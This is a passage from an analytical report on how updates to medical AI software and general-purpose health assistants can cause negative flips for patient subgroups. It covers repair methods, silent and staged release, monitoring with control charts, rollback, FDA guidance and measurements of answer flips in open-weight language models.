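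In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) reject a general halt to updates because unchanged software stops fitting its environment. They note that a shift in subgroup performance may not trigger a new assessment under the EU's AI Act, even though it affects how far doctors should rely on the software. They want users to learn about changes that matter to them. This could help doctors be more skeptical of the new version's answers for the small group it harms, but those patients would still lose the correct answers the old version gave.

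### The lack of a public precedent

There seems to be no well-known case of a regulator openly weighing an update's benefit to most patients against its harm to an identifiable group. The public documents on retrained devices would rarely reveal such a conflict. Wu and colleagues found six retrained devices, one of which analyzes calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. The only explanation of the retraining in its FDA document is that "the algorithm was retrained on a larger database". The document for another of the six, a device that looks for rib fractures, is similarly vague.

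FDA reviewers may have seen losses like the small group's and accepted or rejected them in private. If so, other manufacturers can't learn what FDA considers acceptable, and hospitals can't judge whether they agree. When FDA authorizes a retrained device that performs worse for some group of patients, it should publish the size of the loss and the reason for accepting it.

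## Repairing an update or limiting who receives it

If testing shows that an update harms a group, the developer can repair the model or limit who receives the update. Repair is worth trying first, because if it succeeds, the developer has only one version to test and maintain.

### Adding back old data

The simplest repair is to retrain on the old and new data together. In the pneumothorax experiment, that would have meant including some images from the original hospital.

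Old data can also be misleading if equipment or treatment has changed. In its December 2024 guidance on change plans, FDA asks manufacturers how newer data will complement or replace older data, and what criteria they will use to remove obsolete data. Removing data by date alone could eliminate the only images from an old scanner model that some hospitals still use.

More data can't resolve a conflict between groups that look identical to the model. In the earlier two-hospital example, haze on an X-ray means infection in 70% of cases at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. If the developer adds back A's images until they make up more than 60% of the hazy ones, the model flags every hazy image again. That restores the correct answers lost at A but brings back the false alarms at B.

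Giving the model the name of the hospital each image comes from works better. The model can then flag patients with haze at A and clear those at B, which is correct for 770 of 1,000 patients with haze in the new mix, compared with 650 if it clears them all.

### Separate cutoffs

A group can also lose out because an update raises everyone else's scores. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) studies an update that adds lab results to a model that ranks emergency patients by their probability of being admitted to the hospital. The top 20% go on an alert list. The data covered 78,475 visits to one hospital, and 83% of patients had lab results three hours after arrival. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the model on the same patients without the lab results.

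| | Share of admitted patients without labs who made the list | Share of all admitted patients who made the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without lab results | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Updated with lab results | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Updated, with separate cutoffs | 18.7% | 38.1% |

The update put more admitted patients on the list overall, but it almost stopped listing those without lab results. It had learned, correctly, that untested patients are usually at lower risk, and its risk estimates for them were more accurate than the retrained model's. But it was no better at ranking them against each other, so the ones who needed admission moved down the list with the rest.

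To fix this, Siddappa and colleagues kept the updated scores but set separate cutoffs for tested and untested patients, so that untested patients had the same share of the list as under the retrained model. This required no further training and worked almost as well at a second hospital. There, the update reduced the share of untested admitted patients on the list from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate cutoffs brought it back to 22.4%.

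In a test set of about 23,600 visits, separate cutoffs put roughly 130 more untested admitted patients on the list but roughly 170 fewer tested ones. That is probably a good trade because doctors have already begun to investigate the tested patients, but the study did not measure whether an alert changed anyone's care.

Separate cutoffs also don't ensure fairness within the group they protect. Of the untested Black patients at the first hospital who were later admitted, the list included 14.2% under the retrained model, 3.9% under the update and only 11.7% with separate cutoffs.

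### Penalizing lost correct answers

A developer can also train the new version to keep what the old one got right. Ötles and colleagues do this by changing the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

loss = *α* × prediction error + (1 − *α*) × (1 − approximate compatibility)

Prediction error here is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes a model most for being confident and wrong. Compatibility is their rank-based measure, the share of the old version's correct rankings that the new version keeps. Setting *α* to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting it to 0 optimizes only for compatibility.

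The compatibility has to be approximate because training makes many tiny adjustments, and a ranking that is simply right or wrong doesn't show whether an adjustment helped. Ötles and colleagues replace right and wrong with a smooth function:

*σ*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*sd*))

Here *d* is the ill patient's score minus the healthy patient's, and *s* sets how sharply the function rises. If *s* is 10, a pair gets a weight of about 0.95 when the old version scored the ill patient 0.3 higher, and about 0.05 when it scored the ill patient 0.3 lower. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on rankings that the old version got right.

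They tested this on the MIMIC-III intensive care records described earlier. With *α* = 0.5, average compatibility was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for the best standard updates, a gain of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035). This means the update reversed about 3.4% of the old version's correct rankings instead of 5.3%.

AUROC was 0.009 lower. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval ran from −0.030 to +0.011, so a meaningful loss remains possible. The researchers tried 121 combinations of *α* and the weight they used to choose among finished models. In 57 of them, compatibility improved significantly without a significant loss of AUROC.

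The larger study by Siddappa and colleagues found a clearer drop in performance. When they added a slightly different version of this penalty to the admission model, AUROC fell by 0.012, with an interval from 0.0117 to 0.0131. Among patients without lab results, the update also corrected fewer of the old version's ranking errors. The share of untested admitted patients on the alert list rose from 4.2% to 11.3%, still well below 18.8%. The penalty protects rankings on average, so a particular group can still lose places on an alert list.

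Choosing *α* is also difficult, since few doctors could say whether 0.5 is too high. A limit on lost correct answers is easier to judge. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) sets such a limit and then looks for the largest benefit within it.

In the experiment, which was not medical, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images learned to decline unanswerable ones. With a standard cutoff, the model declined 92% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 correct answers on 5,626 answerable ones. With a cutoff chosen on separate data to limit losses to 0.5%, it lost only 8 correct answers but declined only 74% of the unanswerable questions. A regulator could write a limit like this into an acceptance criterion, but the manufacturer would still have to check it on new patients.

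### Distillation and margin-preserving training

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs as well as to match the correct labels. Imitating the old version can reduce negative flips, but imitating it everywhere would also preserve its mistakes. One solution is to give extra weight to the cases it got right:

penalty = sum over all cases of (*a* + *b* × *c*) × distance between the two versions' outputs

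Here *c* is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the imitation.

Ricci and colleagues compared several forms of distillation with their own method, margin-preserving training, which is for updates that add new categories. Such updates can shrink the margins by which the original categories outscore competing categories. During training, the method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores, so the model has to learn to recognize the original categories by a wider margin. The developer removes the bonus after training.

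The bonus alone makes the model worse at recognizing the new categories. To limit this, the model also imitates both the old version and a reference model trained on all the categories in the ordinary way.

In their main ImageNet test, the old model knew half of the 1,000 categories and had an error rate of 25.6% on them. The updates had these results:

| Training method | Negative flip rate | Error rate, original categories | Error rate, all categories |
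|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.3% | 28.4% | 32.9% |
| Distillation from the old model | 10.9% | 27.7% | 32.7% |
| Distillation from the old model and eight new ones | 10.2% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Margin-preserving | 8.2% | 24.7% | 32.8% |

Ricci and colleagues measured negative flips as a share of all test images and found a rate of 9.15% with ordinary training and 6.09% with their method. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, margin-preserving training reduced the negative flip rate from 21% to 14%. The rate fell by about a third in both tests.

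These results are encouraging, but most tests of such methods use ordinary images and don't show whether the remaining flips fall mainly on one group. The bonus is also useless for a model that answers the same yes-or-no question before and after the update, because the update adds no new category. Distillation would still work there.

A developer can also blend the old and new versions. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a method by Schumann and colleagues that reduces negative flips by mixing the two models' weights. *Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) instead mixes the predictions of models that estimate the time until an event such as death. This method needs only the old model's predictions, so it would suit a hospital that doesn't have the manufacturer's training data. If the old version estimates a patient's risk at 70% and the new one at 40%, an equal blend gives 55%, which still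 triggers an alert set at 50%. But the blend would also keep some of the old version's false alarms.

### Site-specific versions and exclusions

If none of these repairs works, the manufacturer can limit the update to the hospitals where it helps. Software can do part of this. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) describes a system that adapts an imaging model to a new hospital, compares the result with the supplied model, and replaces the supplied model only after checking the local evidence. A small hospital may have too few patients for a convincing check. Site-specific versions also don't help if the same hospital treats both the patients the update helps and those it harms.

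Another option is to tell doctors not to use the software for the harmed group. But if doctors working without the software are right for 65% of the small group, excluding those patients leaves them worse off than either version would. Exclusion makes sense only if doctors do better without the software.

### Sending some patients to the old version

In the 1,000-patient example, the best result comes from using both versions:

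| | Large group, correct | Small group, correct | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version for everyone | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| New version for everyone | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| New for the large group, old for the small group | 810 | 80 | 890 |

This prevents the small group's loss without taking anything from the large group. Some negative flips remain, because 15 patients in the large group still lose a correct answer.

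Fibresolve, the lung scan software, already uses its first version for patients whose age, sex or lung capacity is unavailable. This works because the software can detect that the data are missing. It is also easy to identify patients by the scanner used, but not by a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

Mistakes in sorting patients can quickly erase the benefit. Suppose the software recognizes 80% of the small group but also gives 5% of the large group the old version. If those patients are typical of their groups, the total is 886. If 20% of the large group gets the old version instead, the total is 880, no better than giving everyone the new version. A given error rate matters more in the large group because it has nine times as many patients.

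The calculation also assumes that one patient's result doesn't depend on anyone else's score, which is false for a ranked list. When Siddappa and colleagues kept the original model's scores for patients without lab results, only 13.9% of the untested admitted patients made the list, compared with 18.7% under separate cutoffs. The untested patients stayed in the same order relative to one another, but tested patients moved ahead of them.

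The benefit of splitting patients between versions must also appear in new data. If two equally accurate versions gave different results for 20 patients in each of 20 groups of 100, choosing whichever version did better in each group would appear to gain about 35 correct answers by chance. In the 1,000-patient example, an 80% chance of confirming a true 10-point loss in the small group would require about 150 new patients from that group.

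Some ways of grouping patients create legal problems. If software chooses a version by race, race becomes an input to the product even if neither version uses it. Hospitals are expected to look for such inputs under the US anti-discrimination rule. Choosing a version by sex or age, or setting separate cutoffs for these groups, raises the same issue.

Sorting patients by the cause of the problem, such as an old scanner or a missing test, is safer, but the cause can still be linked to race. At the second hospital in the study by Siddappa and colleagues, 62% of Black patients and 69% of White patients had lab results after three hours.

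Finally, someone has to maintain both versions. If three updates in a row each leave a different group on the version they replace, the manufacturer will have four versions in use. The old version may also become less accurate, and once its accuracy in the small group falls below 70%, sending those patients to it does more harm than good. The manufacturer should therefore retest both versions regularly and treat the split as temporary while it collects more data from the small group.

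### Whether a US change plan can cover local versions

A US change plan can cover local versions if FDA authorizes them as part of the plan. FDA's list of questions for manufacturers mentions changes for a single patient, provider, care unit or hospital. The labeling should describe the versions available to the user, including any site-specific changes. IMDRF's international document says a plan may also describe how the manufacturer will deploy, monitor and document local versions separately, and how it will work with the hospitals involved.

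The manufacturer, however, has to describe the local conditions in advance. If its plan covers only a global update and testing reveals worse performance on one old scanner, keeping the previous version for that scanner would probably depart from the plan. Removing patients scanned on that machine from the device's stated uses would probably need a new submission too, because FDA considers most changes to those uses hard to assess in advance.

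A manufacturer could add a fallback rule to its plan that keeps a listed group on the previous version if an update fails the non-inferiority test for that group, until a later update passes. None of FDA's examples includes such a rule, but it would fit the agency's recommendation that planned changes be specific and testable. It would let the large group benefit from the update without making the small group accept it.

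## Releasing an update, telling users and reversing it

An update that passes its tests can still harm patients once hospitals use it. The tests may have included too few of the patients at risk, or doctors may respond to the new version in ways that stored records can't show. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes how hospitals typically limit this danger. They read the list of changes, run their own acceptance test, install the update in a few places and watch it closely. Before they install it everywhere, they set the conditions for going back to the old version.

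Most of these steps are slow to reveal harm to a small group. Suppose the hospitals in the 1,000-patient example see 500 patients a month, including 50 from the small group, and learn the true diagnosis of only five of those 50. As before, the update lowers accuracy for the group from 80% to 70%.

### Running the new version silently

In silent running, the new version scores current patients in the background while doctors see only the old version's results, so its errors can't affect anyone's care. Within days, a hospital can spot problems that can be detected without knowing a patient's diagnosis, such as missing inputs or a jump in the number of alerts. Silent running would have exposed the outdated cutoffs in the tuberculosis comparisons.

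A loss of accuracy takes longer to find, because someone has to establish which version was right. Confirming the small group's loss would require roughly 150 known diagnoses, which would take 30 months to collect at five a month. The large group, with 45 a month, would supply that many in a little over three months.

The hospital could compare the two versions faster by having experts work out the true diagnosis whenever the versions disagree, since only those cases show which version is better. If the diagnosis is yes-or-no, the versions disagree about 20% of the small group, or 10 patients a month, and the hospital can see those disagreements immediately. The five diagnoses confirmed each month in ordinary care include only one of these cases on average. If experts diagnosed all 10, the hospital would collect 30 informative cases in three months instead of 30 months.

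The hospital may also have enough patients already in its stored records. Two and a half years of records would contain 150 confirmed diagnoses from the group, but the records are useful only if neither version was trained on them.

The update produces a net gain of 15 correct answers a month across all 500 patients, so running it silently for three months would forgo 45 correct answers, and running it silently for 30 months would forgo 450. Protecting the small group seems to justify waiting three months but not 30.

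### Releasing the update in stages

In a staged release, a few hospitals use the new version before the rest. The US veterans' health system did this with a software patch, which went to test sites for evaluation before a national release, according to the patch's deployment guide, VA (2023). The guide also includes a procedure for returning to the previous version.

A staged release limits how many patients a bad update can reach. It also shows how staff react, such as whether they start ignoring alerts. But it reveals almost nothing about accuracy in a small group. If the first stage covers a tenth of the hospitals, those hospitals would supply one confirmed diagnosis from the group every two months, and collecting 150 would take 25 years. A few trouble-free weeks there are therefore almost no evidence that the update is safe for those patients.

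The manufacturer could start with hospitals that treat many of the patients most likely to be harmed, but those patients would then get the update first. Running the update silently at the same hospitals would provide the same information about accuracy without that risk.

### How a more accurate version can worsen decisions

Running an update silently or testing it on stored records doesn't show what doctors will do with its new answers. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. A doctor uses software that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to the hospital, and learns over a year that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions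 for elderly patients, which are now its least reliable.

They tested the idea with paid online workers, who played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead choose an option that always solved the task but paid nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every judgment earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

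Each worker judged 150 objects. After the 75th, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For a second group, the update was compatible, meaning that it added no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

The study's payments show why the third kind of update is dangerous. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly, and all of the new version's errors fall on objects the worker trusts:

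| Per 100 objects | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Incompatible update, new pattern learned | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

In the experiment, workers given the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Compatible updates improved results. Performance stabilized again once workers had learned the new pattern.

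The effect could be larger or smaller in a hospital than in this game. The workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, while a doctor may wait months or never find out, so relearning could take far longer. But Bansal and colleagues deliberately designed the task so that nobody could learn to solve it, and a doctor's own expertise should catch some of the new errors. They didn't test clinicians, and neither did Ötles and colleagues, who adapted their compatibility measure for medicine. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence of its size in a clinic.

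Ordinary retraining can produce incompatible updates. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in the hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the model kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers, compared with 76% for a neural network. A marketed device would start with much more data, so its updates should usually be less disruptive.

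The study also distinguishes compatibility for all users from compatibility for one user. An update is "locally compatible" for a user if it adds no errors in the cases where that user trusts the software. A negative flip is therefore less dangerous if doctors already double-check the software's output for that kind of patient, which is a strong reason to tell them where the new errors are.

### Whether users can understand what changed

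Hatherley doubts that telling users about an update is enough. He argues that updates create "update opacity", where even experts can't explain why the current version gives a different answer from the previous one for the same input.

A doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, may get two different diagnoses. She then has to reconcile them with each other as well as with her own judgment. Hatherley worries that tired users will defer to the software, or assume that the latest version is right even though it may not be.

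Common explanation tools, such as maps of the image regions that influenced a result, don't solve this because they describe only the current version. Hatherley considers a tool that would compare two versions and explain why each gave its answer. Its explanations would still be approximations, and a plausible but false one could make a doctor overconfident. He also discusses "update cards", which would list changes in performance, training data and known biases. These could overload users, and he thinks they would be too general to help with a particular decision.

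Hatherley argues that patients depend on how well the doctor and the software perform together, which a test of the software alone doesn't measure. The Bansal experiment supports this point, which he makes in answer to the objection that doctors don't need to understand software that tests have shown to be reliable.

Another reply is that Hatherley applies a double standard, since human experts change their minds and medical guidelines change too, often without doctors knowing why. He accepts that these changes can also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful. But he argues that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, that small updates can dramatically alter software's answers, and that software influences far more decisions. The first point is weaker than it looks because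 people also invent reasons after the fact, but the point about the number of decisions is convincing.

Still, a doctor can respond sensibly to an update without understanding it. If an update card showed that accuracy had fallen from 80% to 70% for patients scanned on a particular machine, the doctor could check those patients' results more carefully, even if nobody knew the cause. Hatherley's objection that such information is too general applies to negative flips scattered among all patients, but much less to a loss concentrated in one group.

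### What FDA asks manufacturers to tell users

In its December 2024 guidance on change plans, FDA recommends that labeling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will be informed of updates, for example through a version history. It should not describe improvements that the user's version doesn't have yet. Brown and Szewczyk report that the August 2025 guidance also covers labeling.

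FDA's appendix of questions for manufacturers also covers communication with users:

- How will users see the version number when they review a result?
- Can they read the new labeling before installing an update, or opt out of it?
- How will the manufacturer disclose known biases, and any change in them?

The version number is easy to display, and without it, a doctor who sees two different results for one patient a month apart can't tell whether the patient or the software changed.

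A hospital that treats many patients from the small group could protect them by opting out of the update. But if the labeling gives only the new version's accuracy, 88%, the hospital has no reason to refuse it. FDA wants manufacturers to tell users about differences in performance, and the useful comparison here is between the old and new versions in each group. Opting out can also be a mistake, as it probably was for many of the organizations still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025.

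Dabek and colleagues recorded how manufacturers with authorized change plans intend to notify users. Among devices with a notification plan, Eglovitch reports these shares:

| Method | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Changes to labeling or instructions | 70% |
| Notice in the software itself | 33% |
| Direct correspondence | 30% |
| Release notes | 18% |

Just over half planned to use at least two methods. Since only 43 devices had plans at all, these percentages describe about 30 products.

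The most common way to tell users about an update is probably the one a busy doctor is least likely to notice. A message inside the software reaches people as they use it. Davis and colleagues cite a widely used surgical risk calculator, which displays a banner about recent updates and invites users to report concerns. They add that a banner may not be enough to explain an extensive revision.

### Monitoring a small group after release

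After release, the hospital or manufacturer can track the new version's errors on a control chart. This tool from factory quality control raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. Feng and colleagues explain that a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as quickly as possible.

With five confirmed diagnoses a month, a hospital might use a simple rule, such as an alarm whenever three of the five results are wrong. Or it could use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which includes results from earlier months. In one version, a running total starts at zero. Each wrong answer adds 3 and each right answer subtracts 1, but the total never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 20. These weights are suited to detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30%, because they are roughly proportional to the logarithms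 of 0.30/0.20 and 0.70/0.80, which measure how strongly a wrong or right answer counts for or against such a rise.

The table shows average waiting times, calculated on the assumption that each patient's result is independent of the others:

| Alarm rule | False alarm, if accuracy is still 80% | Detection, if it fell to 70% | Detection, if it fell to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more wrong in a month | 17 months | 6 months | 2 months |
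| 4 or more wrong in a month | 12 years | 32 months | 5 months |
| CUSUM total reaches 20 | 9 years | 14 months | 4 months |

Any of these rules would detect a collapse within months. For the 10-point loss in the example, the hospital has to choose between frequent false alarms and a long delay. The CUSUM chart offers the best compromise, but the small group would have a net loss of about 70 correct answers before the chart raised an alarm.

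Real delays can be longer than those in the table. Feng and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as death or a second cancer, become known only long after the prediction. If diagnoses take six months to confirm, every detection time grows by six months. A hospital that applied the first rule to 20 such groups would also get more than one false alarm a month.

Charting the model's inputs doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. The charts could quickly show that a hospital had changed its scanners, for example, but not whether the model's answers had become worse.

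Hospitals can also shorten the delay by pooling data. Davis and colleagues warn that small organizations may be unable to tell a real decline from noise, and suggest exploring whether existing networks for exchanging health records could support joint monitoring. They also note that users may notice a failing tool before the problem appears on any chart, so hospitals should give staff an easy way to report suspicious results.

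An alarm after an update may be caused by a change in the patients rather than by the update. To find out, the hospital can keep running the old version after the release without showing its results to clinicians. If both versions have become less accurate, going back to the old one won't help.

In its appendix, FDA asks how manufacturers will identify changes in performance in subpopulations and respond if they discover a high-risk group they hadn't recognized. It also asks how they will track adverse events for each update, as well as diagnostic errors that don't meet the definition of an adverse event. For example, a missed illness that another test catches a week later may never appear in an official report.

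### Going back to the old version

The appendix also includes a question about whether there will be criteria or a plan for rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version. Rollback removes an update's benefits along with its harms. In the example, if everyone were rolled back, the small group would regain five correct answers a month but the large group would lose 20. Rolling back only the small group would restore its five correct answers and preserve the large group's 20.

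These two kinds of rollback need different triggers. Returning the small group to the old version does little harm if the alarm is false, so three wrong answers out of five could justify it temporarily while experts review the cases. A full rollback should require stronger evidence, unless the errors are so dangerous that waiting would be reckless.

A rollback can repeat the problem in the Bansal experiment, because doctors who have adapted to the new version have to relearn the old one's weaknesses. The old version also has to work with the hospital's current records software and cutoffs. Keeping it running silently for some months after the update would reveal incompatibilities before anyone needed it.

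Sometimes neither version is good enough, and the hospital has to pause the software. Davis and colleagues say there is still no guidance on when a change in fairness between groups justifies a pause. As with excluding a group, the test is whether doctors do better without the software.

### When a past patient's result changes

FDA's question about rerunning earlier patients' data also covers whether patients and users will be able to see the new results. It doesn't specify who should be told about a meaningful change, or when.

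The right answer depends on the direction of the change. In the version of the 1,000-patient example with 200 ill patients, rerunning everyone would give these results:

| Old result → new result | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared → flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged → cleared | 70 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 910 | 170 |

Half of the 20 newly flagged patients are ill, and the old version missed them. If a second test could still help, their doctors should be told quickly and should contact the patients. Contacting them would be worthwhile for a possible cancer but pointless for a sepsis warning from last year.

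The 70 newly cleared patients call for more caution, because 20 of them are ill. Many will already have had a follow-up test, which is better evidence than either version's result. A doctor could reconsider a treatment based mainly on the old result, but should never stop it just because the new version gives a different one.

Whether a changed result is likely to be a correction also depends on the patient's group. In the large group, 55 of the 70 changed results are corrections. In the small group, 15 of the 20 are new errors, so a letter telling those patients that their earlier result was wrong would be incorrect three times out of four. Changed results should therefore normally go first to the doctor now responsible for the patient, with both version numbers and each version's accuracy in the patient's group. The hospital can arrange this better than the manufacturer because it knows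 who the patients are and what happened to them next.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls show that AI devices go wrong in use, but not how often an update is the cause. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized up to November 2024. Sixty of them were associated with 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

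The summary doesn't separate faults that an update introduced from faults in the original software. An update can also be the remedy for a recall, so a recall close in time to an update is weak evidence that the update caused the fault. A loss of accuracy like the small group's might never lead to a recall, because overall accuracy rose and each error would look like an isolated mistake.

In 2025, FDA was still seeking advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and AHA (2025) responded on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. Unique device identifiers may already provide part of the solution. According to FDA's 2024 guidance, devices that must carry one on their label need a new one for each new version. If recall notices and adverse-event reports always included that identifier, investigators could count the problems that began with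 an update.

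## How updates change the health answers of general-purpose assistants

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, a conversational AI system offered for many tasks rather than a single medical purpose. An update that gave 0.1% of those people a worse answer than before would affect 230,000 people a week. Finding these people is harder than it would be with a medical device, because more parts of the system can change and its answers are free text.

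### What can change without the user knowing

The developer can change at least five things that affect an assistant's answers:

- Model weights: the developer retrains or replaces the model, as with a medical device.
- System instructions: the developer adds hidden text to each conversation that tells the model how to behave.
- Safety filters: separate software blocks some answers before the user sees them.
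- Search tools: the assistant may look things up online before it answers.
- Routing: software chooses which of several models answers.

Only the first replaces the model, but any of them can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Web search can make a model's answers much more accurate. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of questions about Australian clinical policy, turning on search improved all ten models, to between 84% and 95% accuracy. Search didn't mislead the models on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, though the researchers had expected it to. Search also helps with a weakness that retraining may not fix. Every model tested in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) was less accurate on recent medical guidelines than on older ones, possibly because fewer texts discuss the recent ones.

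Which model answers a health question can depend on the conversation or on what the user pays. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes an update that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that since August 2026, free users have had GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while paying subscribers can use GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of questions from clinicians, Luna scored 44.1 out of 100 and Sol scored 54.0, so a user who cancels a subscription may get worse health answers the same day.

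The model's name alone doesn't identify which version answered. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August release, ChatGPT's ordinary chat uses the August version of Sol, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still use the July version.

Published test scores also may not reflect changes to the filters, because OpenAI runs its safety tests on disallowed content without the filters. Training a model to decline more questions can also make it lose correct answers. With one such method, Zhang found that accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

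### When a changed answer counts as a flip

An update can improve one part of an assistant's health answer and make another part worse. A scan model outputs "tumor" or "no tumor", but an assistant asked about a headache may write 300 words that name the likely cause, recommend a painkiller and give a dose that is too high. The next version might correct the dose but no longer mention the symptoms that require emergency care.

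One solution is to score each part of an answer separately. OpenAI's HealthBench test has 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria written by a group of 262 physicians, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion can then have its own positive or negative flip, but combining the criteria into one score hides those flips.

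Another language model often grades the answers, which adds a source of error. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) warns that the grader's biases can affect a comparison between models. A developer that changes the grader between versions could record flips that never happened, just as one that changes the reference test for tuberculosis could.

Answers also vary because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. In *AusClinBench*, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 results, or 97.2%. Rewording the questions changed the answers more. Across the ten models, answers stayed consistent 67% to 93% of the time, though the researchers reworded only 15 questions.

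Random variation can look like a flip. If the old version answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*, then one answer from each will show a negative flip with probability

*p*(1 − *q*).

If both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a single comparison will still show a negative flip (the old version right and the new one wrong) 9% of the time. The developer therefore has to ask each version the same question repeatedly and compare how often each is right. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% on one question, with 80% power, requires about 60 answers from each version.

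Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version of two small language models 2,000 exam questions ten times. He borrowed a measure that psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed:

reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference.

From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Answers reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and got worse on 12.7%. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law.

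Cacioli also found that, for an update of another model, Llama, a single run would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it did show would not have been reliable. These figures are rough, because he used the same standard error for every question. For Qwen, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable, but if a model is right half the time, chance produces a gap that large in about half of all comparisons. However, 84% of Qwen's reliably changed questions shifted by at least four answers in ten, which is too much for chance to explain.

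### Negative flips in open-weight models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) contains the most detailed count of flips in language models. It covers five updates to open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. It also covers Llama 2 to 3 as an extreme case, because the new model was much stronger.

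Each version answered every question once, with the randomness turned off. The table shows the range across the five main updates.

| Benchmark | Task | Correct before | Negative flips | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 826–1,245 | 217–365 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 126–147 | 38–61 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School math | 559–1,196 | 31–132 | 3–24% |
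| MATH | Harder math | 449–3,437 | 115–248 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Writing programs | 43–125 | 10–17 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Writing programs | 121–296 | 17–40 | 10–14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, so these losses nearly always came with an overall gain. The GPQA rates probably exaggerate the harm, because the old versions were right about 30% of the time on questions with four options, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

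Sheng and Lu then looked for a warning signal that could identify a likely flip when a user asks a question. The simplest is the new version's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. Another, likelihood drift, compares how probable the two versions find the new version's answer:

drift = average over the answer of (log probability under new version − log probability under old version).

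The average covers the words and word fragments in the answer. A high value means the new version assigns a high probability to an answer the old one would probably not have given.

No signal reliably separated flips from preserved answers in every test. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone did so fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. On HumanEval, its AUROC ranged from 0.80 down to 0.42, which is worse than chance. Adding likelihood drift raised the 0.42 by about 0.2 but lowered the AUROC for another update by 0.11. Flips also did not simply occur on the questions that were hard for the old version, especially in programming.

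Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the type of answer explains the difference. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer is informative because the answer depends on one choice, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and fail because of one line. This hypothesis is worrying for health advice, since a long, fluent answer can contain one dangerous dose.

These AUROCs cover only questions the old version got right, but when a user asks something new, a developer usually doesn't know whether the old version would have got it right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

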